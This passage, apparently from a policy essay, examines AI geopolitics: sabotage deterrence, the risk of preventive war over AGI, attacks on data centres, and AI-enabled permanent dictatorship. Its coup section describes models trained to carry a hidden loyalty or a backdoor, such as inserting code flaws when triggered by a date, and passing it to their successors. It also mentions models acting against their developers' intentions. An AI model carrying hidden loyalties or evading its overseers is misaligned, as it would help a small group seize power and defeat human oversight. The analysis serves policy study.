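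Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act against a rival's AI project. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. A government could add computing power gradually, without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one such moment, when AI systems begin to design their successors without human help. They add that a vague threat can still work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid.

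A red line is useful only if there is time to act after someone crosses it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, examines what sabotage would require, including outsiders' ability to detect and interrupt the dangerous stage. Abecassis fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. That would be enough time for a cyberattack, but perhaps not for a careful decision about whether to launch one.

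The threat of sabotage may also be too mild. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues point out that a country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. A determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, because the government would have to spend money on protection, and that a government which protected its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports a smaller claim, that the threat might delay a bid for dominance without preventing it. The other countries would then have to decide whether to use force.

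Rehman and colleagues also warn that bad intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without their proposals. That may be true, but a government that expects sabotage could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Delaney adds that data centres are so important to the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see limited sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

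### When sabotage is the equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which RAND published in June 2026, gives less reason for optimism about what sabotage would achieve. Its model begins with a single round of a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

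Root's model contains the same trap as the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, except that the two countries sabotage each other instead of rushing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep countries from racing, so that few attacks take place, but in Root's model both countries attack.

Root then adds powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because players in many such games, including the one Abraham and colleagues studied, can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. One possible reason is that a country that falls far enough behind may never get the chance to punish a cheat.

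In Root's model, the countries can cooperate only when they also take account of dangers that build up over time and threaten both of them, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI systems with the wrong goals. Katzke and Futerman take a similar view, that shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Neither work can show which game the two governments are playing, because that depends on how their leaders rank the outcomes, and the leaders may not know their own rankings until a crisis comes.

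### What state control adds

If American AI were about to make the United States overwhelmingly powerful, China would have the same reason to worry whether a federal laboratory or OpenAI had built it. But a rival is more likely to see an AI project as a weapons programme if a government runs it.

Other countries have more reason to fear a national project than a company that wants them as customers, because the project answers to leaders who want an advantage over them. Its supporters often say so openly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Chinese officials who read that will not assume that the programme's aims are peaceful, even if most of its computers end up being used for medical research. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project because they think its supporters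 assume that rivals would accept permanent inferiority when they could try to prevent it.

State control can also make the work harder to see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied what happens when a state can choose to gain power by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may attack without firm evidence that the investment exists.

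AI companies reveal a lot about their progress when they sell new models, which Chinese researchers can test. They keep some stronger models private, but they have a commercial reason to release them eventually, which a classified project would not have. Satellites would probably still show the project's data centres, so a rival might know that it existed but not how close it was to success. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House, sees such ambiguity as a source of miscalculation, and argues that faster AGI development could make relations more stable by resolving it.

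A single project would also be a better target. Katzke and Futerman note that strict security tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could do more damage. If those places were remote and had no commercial customers, an attacker would kill fewer people and disrupt fewer businesses, and might expect a milder response. Several companies with data centres in many states and countries would be much harder to stop with a single attack.

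Better security could also make war more likely. The guards, vetting and secure networks that protect model weights from theft also stop foreign spies from seeing that a project is still harmless, and make the project harder to sabotage quietly. A rival might therefore attack before the defences are ready. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should not want data centres to have the highest level of cybersecurity, which is what most supporters of a national project want.

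But private ownership may not offer much protection from these suspicions. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of US state power, even though AlphaGo only played a board game and DeepMind was a London company with an American owner.

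They would have more evidence for that view today. Patell and Guest mention that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Since then, American intelligence officials have reportedly used an Anthropic model against Chinese networks. Americans make the same judgement about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the Communist Party removes the boundaries between the state, the armed forces and private companies. The report treats the models of at least seven Chinese developers as a threat to US national security.

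Chinese military researchers' comments on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, are weak evidence of what would make their government start a war. But they do suggest that nationalizing AI companies would change Chinese opinion less than one might expect, because many advisers to China's armed forces already see those companies as part of the American state. Secrecy might matter more. DeepMind played AlphaGo's matches in public and published an account of how it worked, so Chinese researchers could judge its abilities for themselves, which they could not do with a secret government project.

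## How likely is war during the transition, and what could prevent it?

No government is known to have attacked another country to stop its AI development, so estimates of the danger rest on theory, exercises and the history of other weapons, and they differ widely. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the high end.

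### What a leader would have to believe

A later version of the RAND paper, which Clark (2025) summarised in *Import AI 430*, lists four things that matter to a leader considering an attack: the size and speed of the expected shift in power, the chance that an attack would prevent it, what the leader's country would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without going to war.

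A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose a leader thinks that nuclear war and domination by a rival would be equally bad. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will gain overwhelming power and abuse it, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *e* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Attacking then looks worthwhile if

*qs > e*.

If *s* is 50% and *e* is 4%, the leader attacks when *q* is above 8%. If *e* is instead one in three, *q* has to be above 67%. The calculation overstates the case for attacking, because it ignores the other downsides of an attack and assumes that a successful one ends the threat for good.

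Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. The leaders would also have to believe that force would work without starting a general war. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this. If AI takes years to change factories and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up, and *q* stays low.

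In RAND exercises where participants advised a simulated US government during an AI crisis, those who expected that the first country would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). This suggests that such beliefs affect decisions, but the participants did not have to live with the consequences, and real officials might choose differently.

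The revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology can do and might have better weapons, so it would see a higher *s* and a lower *e*. The United States could therefore be the attacker as easily as the victim. A government that ran the leading AI project would control both the monopoly and the armed forces that could defend it.

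### Reasons for doubt and for worry

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

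Chinese leaders may be particularly hard to alarm. Delaney notes that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government. But he finds that it is not the guiding goal for China's AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

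The first of these reasons will weaken as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962, when President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to stop the Soviet Union from basing nuclear missiles there. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Still, he chose a blockade over the air strike that some advisers wanted.

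War could also start without a decision to attack an AI project. An AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's advanced chips. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. Rendall and colleagues describe a country that enters a confrontation unaware that its opponent has already broken into its military networks, so both sides could expect to win.

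### Would nuclear weapons still protect a country?

To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all the weapons the rival launched. Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that neither is likely.

A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them worked. Even at 99.99% each, at least one step would fail about one time in ten, and the attacker might then lose several cities.

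The defender could make its nuclear forces harder to disable with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans easy to search, China could move missile submarines inland to Qinghai Lake. A missile shield would face similar problems, because an opponent could smuggle bombs into the country or use missiles that change course unpredictably.

If Fearon is right, faster economic growth would not let a country with AGI conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. AGI might not bring easy victories even in conventional war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that countries using it would face many of the problems that make decisive victories rare today.

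Fearon's argument is weaker for small or exposed nuclear forces, and China has roughly 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States. Fearon expects a threatened state to protect its weapons but admits that the precautions could create new dangers. For example, a government might keep missiles ready to launch at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

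Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can predict what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons, any more than gorillas could predict how humans might defeat gorillas. This is a good reason to avoid confidence, but it gives leaders little help in deciding what to do. Fearon points out that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

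Leaders' beliefs about whether a disarming attack is possible may matter more than whether it is. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, notes that fear of such an attack could lead to war even if the attack were impossible.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Leaders have faced a similar choice when a rival was close to building a nuclear bomb. In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. The table shows some of the best-known decisions, including two from after 2000 and one from 1969 about a country that already had the bomb.

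| Target | Country considering force | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | Did not attack, although it alone had nuclear weapons |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Considered an attack and rejected it; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Sounded out other governments about an attack but did not go ahead; China already had the bomb |
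| Iraq, 1980–81 | Iran, then Israel | Iran damaged the Osirak reactor, and Israel destroyed it |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Considered attacking the enrichment plant at Kahuta but did not |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Prepared plans to bomb a reactor, then negotiated; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | United States and Israel | The United States declined to attack, and Israel destroyed a reactor |
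| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Both bombed nuclear sites |

The countries that were attacked had no nuclear weapons. There are exceptions, such as when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq was already losing that war. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is the closest parallel to the case that most worries Burdette and Demelash. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Truman refused.

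This record supports the view that the United States and China would not attack each other's AI projects. But it includes very few decisions about nuclear-armed rivals, and none of those rivals threatened to make everyone else's nuclear weapons useless. A leader who expected a rival's superintelligence to do that would have a stronger motive to attack than Truman had.

Individual leaders also mattered. Rachel Whitlark found that Kennedy seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme, while Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in 1963, was much less interested, though he faced the same programme. An estimate of the danger based only on weapons and economies may therefore be badly wrong for a particular president.

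Attacks also don't always work. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that the destruction of the Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme with far more support than before. Attacks on AI projects would have an additional problem, because bombs can destroy chips but not copies of model weights stored elsewhere. An attacker would therefore want to act before a dangerous model was finished, when the evidence of danger would be weakest.

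### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by an explosion nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Amazon warned that physical damage would slow the recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

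Cloud companies divide a region into separate groups of data centres so that one group can fail without stopping the others. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups in the Emirates at once. Backups that protect customers against a fire or a power cut may therefore fail in a war. Three weeks later, further drone attacks disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain, the company told AFP (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

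Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). It was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported the US military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The attacks show that a country at war may treat a private company's computers as a military target, but not that a country at peace would start a war to destroy them.

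Americans have begun to discuss that possibility openly. In early September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare ways to stop China from reaching AGI. His options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to bombing data centres, which he acknowledged might start a general war. The milder recommendation in CNAS's summary is a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it reckless to bomb data centres because of what they might do in the future.

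Even an exercise can do harm if it becomes public, because Chinese officials who learn that Americans are studying such strikes have more reason to hide their best data centres. Hiding them would worsen American intelligence about them. But without any preparation, a president might have to improvise in a crisis with little idea of what an attack would achieve.

### How many people could die

The harm would depend mainly on whether the war became nuclear. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which no one used nuclear weapons. The United States typically lost about 3,200 troops in three weeks, and China and Taiwan also suffered heavy losses. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output.

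Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people would starve after a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail far from the fighting.

| War | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
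| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, people eat part of the grain now fed to animals, each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive, and farmers do not switch to crops that tolerate cold. Better preparation could save many lives, while rioting or government collapse could increase the death toll.

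The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the climate would hardly change. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter replied that the simulation included too little fuel. The estimates also do not cover a war between the United States and China, which might involve hundreds of weapons or a few thousand. If both countries attacked cities, tens of millions of people could die even without a famine.

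### Promising restraint

Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and reassuring the rival so that it sees no need to attack. In the calculation above, the first lowers *s*, the second raises the attacker's losses, and the third lowers *q*. The threat of punishment works best against open attacks. It does little to deter sabotage or a cyberattack if the victim cannot prove who was responsible.

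Patell and Guest focus on reassurance. The United States would have to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. One method is a costly signal, an action that a government with aggressive plans would be unwilling to take. In an ordinary crisis, mobilizing troops can show that a government is serious because it costs money and creates risks.

Advanced AI makes such signals less reliable. Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. Suppose a government spends $50 billion to show its peaceful intentions. An aggressive government that expected to dominate the world economy would pay that too, so the spending would not show which kind of government it was. A penalty for breaking the promise later would work only if it exceeded the gains from dominance and someone was still strong enough to impose it.

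They call the second difficulty the type shift problem. Most theories of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but a new president may have different ones. Government control could make the problem worse than private development does, because each new president would take direct command of the AI.

A foreclosure guarantee avoids these problems by making it very hard or impossible for the state to use AI to threaten its rivals' survival, whoever is in charge. Patell and Guest also consider smaller steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain abilities. A rival would need to check that every model, including any secret one, had these limits and that nobody could remove them later. The most ambitious ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist.

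Partial reassurance might be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it for conquest. Then *q*, the product of the three, is 10%, just above the 8% at which the rival would attack in the earlier example. If American promises lower the 40% to 20%, *q* falls to 5% and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain that AI could provide a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the same promises would lower *q* only from 40% to 20%, and the rival would still attack.

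### Surviving an attack

A country can also make its AI projects harder to stop. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once they could survive a first strike and retaliate. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

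Burdette and Demelash use "resilience" to mean having many data centres, well protected and far apart, so that no single one is essential. If this lowered an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the rival in the earlier example would attack only if *q* were above 40%. It would then not attack even in the harder case above, after American promises had lowered *q* to 20%.

Spreading data centres across the United States would be expensive and slow. The largest training runs need many chips that can exchange data quickly, which is easier when the chips are in one place. Spreading them out also would not protect the Taiwanese factories that make the chips. Dispersal would be harder for a centralized project than for several companies, because a centralized project would tend to gather its work in fewer places.

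Resilience does not reassure a rival that fears domination. Like strict security, it could tempt the rival to attack before the defences were ready, or to use more force to be sure of success. Defences that lower *s* may also raise *e*, because the only attacks left with a good chance of working would be those most likely to start a nuclear war.

### Mutual assurance

The United States and China could combine these methods. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that each country promise not to attack the other's AI, watch the other's progress closely, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resilient. They could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr sees this as a safer alternative to deterrence by sabotage, and argues that peace during the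 Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

The proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with AI advancing faster in some fields than in others and new discoveries taking years to become weapons or products. No single moment would then give one country total control, and its rival would always have time to respond. If AI began to improve itself within weeks, promises between governments that distrust each other would be much harder to sustain. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected such a leap might attack even if none was coming.

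Close monitoring is also difficult because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the Perry World House collection, civilian and military AI often look the same. To prove that a data centre was not developing weapons, a government might have to reveal its military and commercial secrets. If it refused, the other side would have to rely on spies, whose break-ins could look like preparations for sabotage. A government that controlled its AI developers could open their data centres to inspectors, but it could also order the developers to hide things from the inspectors.

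According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. Such a channel would let each side ask about a suspicious training run before deciding how to respond, though it might not believe the answer.

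## Could control by a government become permanent?

A country that gained a commanding lead in AI without a war could still put its own citizens in danger, because whoever controlled the AI might never have to give up power. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs and obey whoever controls it.
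3. A centralized project would put the most capable AI in the hands of a few people.
4. Those people could then survive the coups, revolts and succession crises that have ended earlier dictatorships.

Control could become permanent even if nobody was planning a dictatorship when the project began. It is enough that someone who later runs the project wants to stay in power and no one can object effectively.

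### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to break up a hostile crowd in Bucharest. When the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and Ceaușescu was a prisoner within three days.

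Refusal does not always work. In the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government sent in the army under other officers and jailed Xu.

Ceaușescu's fall was also unusual, because most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. The cause of the fall is clear in 303 cases. The last column of the table adds what AI might change.

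| How the dictator lost power | Number | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | Guards and officials could be AI systems loyal only to the ruler |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Surveillance could find the organisers, and armed machines would not join the crowd |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | Strikes would do less harm if AI did most of the work |
| Assassination | 20 | Better protection, though probably not perfect |
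| Foreign intervention | 16 | Stronger defences, depending on what other countries have |

If AI had prevented every removal by insiders and changed nothing else, dictators would have been forced out about a third as often. If it had also prevented removals by uprisings and public pressure, only 36 of the 303 removals would remain, or about one in eight. Dictators would have stayed in power much longer, but they would still have grown old and died.

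Insiders matter so much because no court can make a dictator keep a promise to share power. His allies' only protection is the threat to remove him, and they cannot be sure a coup will succeed. For example, a general who would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 30 from a failed one should join only if the chance of success is above 75%. A dictator who replaces part of the army with loyal machines could lower the chance below 75%, and then replace the rest of the army.

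A few dictators have escaped their allies' control without AI. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and notes that Stalin died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army and Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising. They are rare because a dictator must first win several dangerous contests with his allies, but AI could make them much more common.

Dictators' fear of ordinary people also affects how they govern. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated leaders' risks of revolution and coup from factors such as their health. They argue that leaders give people more freedom when revolution is the greater threat, and tighten their rule when elites are. A ruler with loyal AI would have less reason to fear either group, and so less reason to make concessions. The resource curse is a related economic problem, in which rulers who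 get their revenue from natural resources depend less on their people's taxes.

### Replacing people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. They describe how a small group, or even one person, could seize power in a current democracy. The most obvious way is for a head of government to insist that military and police AI obey him personally. If the systems follow even his illegal orders, he no longer has to persuade any officers.

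Someone at an AI developer could also hide the loyalty by training a model to work normally for everyone while secretly serving one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The armed forces might buy these systems, test them and find nothing wrong. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a simple version of this is possible. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that survived years of use and several generations of models would be much harder to create.

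A group with exclusive access to the best AI might not need disloyal systems in the army. It could use the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while anyone who might resist would have weaker tools.

Copies of one AI model will probably all respond to an order in the same way, which could make a coup easier to carry out than with human soldiers. Suppose a coup needs ten human army units. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If copies of one model control the units instead, and they all respond alike with the same 20% chance of refusing, that chance rises to 80%. This uniformity could also protect a democracy, because a model that had reliably learned to refuse illegal orders would refuse them everywhere.

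AI can replace some of these people sooner than others. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. Software can already do much of the reading and listening they did. Patrolling a city or repairing a power station takes robots as well as software. Until robots can do such work cheaply, technicians could switch off the data centres that a ruler's AI depended on, or electricians could go on strike. A ruler would not have to replace everyone, though, if a small force of reliable machines could make the rest afraid to refuse.

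A ruler who dismissed the human guards would also have to trust the AI completely. If its goals differed slightly from the ruler's, nobody could stop it, and the coup would end in a loss of control. Today's models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, as Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. A cautious dictator might keep some human soldiers for that reason. But people who want power badly enough often take terrible risks, and better methods for controlling AI would reduce this risk.

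### What a single project adds

Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 note for Forethought gives several reasons why a single Western project would concentrate power. It would have the resources that are now spread over several companies. Outsiders would have worse AI, since the project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor. The project would also be closer to the government than any company is now, since a president can personally supervise one project much more easily than five.

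A single project would also leave fewer people able to notice a hidden loyalty. If five independent teams each had a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one team found it would be 83%. With one team the chance would be 30%, and that team's managers might have put the loyalty there.

Secrecy would increase the risk of permanent control. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, but only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about one of its plants, the secretary of war told him to stop inquiring. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. Nobody used the bomb to take over the United States, and in 1946 Congress put the programme under a civilian commission. But advanced AI could be used to spy on politicians, run government departments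 and help arrest people, which an atomic bomb cannot do, and building it might take far fewer people than the more than 100,000 who worked on the bomb.

The government could limit a project's powers, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from lobbying and buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A company that stops selling good products loses money to its rivals, whereas a monopoly would be sharing its models only because a policy required it. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would make the project respect the limits once it had enormous power.

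That is the main reason they think centralizing would probably do more harm than good. In their view, it would greatly increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship without doing much to prevent AI systems from taking over. But they call the question "very unclear" and think a good version of either arrangement would be far better than a bad version of it.

Hadshar and Davidson say they could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could protect its model weights, or if someone found a reliable way to restrain such a project. Their judgement also depends on how dangerous they think uncontrolled AI is. They put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought a single project could halve it, might reasonably accept a larger risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson have not calculated this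 trade-off, so their verdict is best read as the opinion of two people who have thought carefully about power.

### How long such rule could last

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in a 2008 book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were so short. Hitler's ended in war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last.

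Permanent control is difficult while freer countries exist. A totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about other countries or it will fall behind them, but leaders who see how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears two developments most: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

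North Korea shows that a state can sometimes survive this dilemma. One family has ruled it since 1948, through two successions, by cutting most people off from the outside world, but this isolation has also caused extreme poverty. AI could let a ruler isolate a population without making the country poor. If laboratories and factories ran on AI, the ruler would not need well-informed scientists and engineers, so the country could keep up with its rivals even if its people knew nothing about those rivals.

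Lasting for decades is much easier than lasting forever. A regime with a 2% chance of collapse each year has only a 13% chance of surviving for a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk has to stay below 0.07%, and for a million years, below about one in 1.4 million. A permanent regime would therefore have to eliminate rare causes of collapse as well as common ones, because even a rare one will eventually happen.

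In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could reduce the risk that far. Human institutions change because their members die, successors have different values, and nobody can be sure what the founders would have wanted. An institution run by AI could avoid these problems in the following way:

1. It records its goals in digital form, either as a detailed text or as AI systems that hold those goals.
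2. It keeps many copies in different places and repairs any that become damaged.
3. When a new question comes up, it starts a fresh copy of the original system and asks what the goals require.
4. AI systems with these goals run the police and the army, and check each other for changes.

Digital copies are powerful because the majority can correct any that go wrong. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the majority corrects the rest at the end of the year. The chance that most copies go wrong in the same year is about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine.

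But this works only if the copies fail independently. If the original system misunderstood its goals, every copy would have the same fault, and voting would preserve it. Something the founders never imagined could also affect all the copies at once. And the founders would have to agree on what to write down, which would be easier for a dictator than for a committee.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution could last for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if no outside force could stop it. They assume that AGI is possible, that its designers can give it the goals they choose, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. The last assumption matters most here because a government that dominated only its own country would still face foreign armies, unless it had a decisive strategic advantage.

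The idea had little detailed support before the 2022 paper. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century might settle the distant future, called it one of the weakest parts of that argument. He had only informal notes by Riedel to rely on. The 2022 paper is much more thorough, but it is about what is technically possible and gives little reason to think that a particular government would attempt permanent control or achieve it.

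Estimates of how likely this is are little more than guesses. In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would appear within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one is left. Caplan hardly considered AI, which he did not find frightening, and he told readers not to lose sleep over the danger. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, takes AI into account but still considers a permanent dictatorship less likely than some other global catastrophes.

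Caplan's estimate of the risk is much higher under a single world government than with many countries, and that difference matters more than the exact figures. Preventing permanent rule may depend mainly on keeping several independent powers, and a project that aims to put one country far ahead of the rest works against that. Caplan also thought that people could accept a world government because of exaggerated fears of catastrophe. Something similar could happen with AI if governments, frightened by an accident, put all development under one authority.

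### Would private control be any safer?

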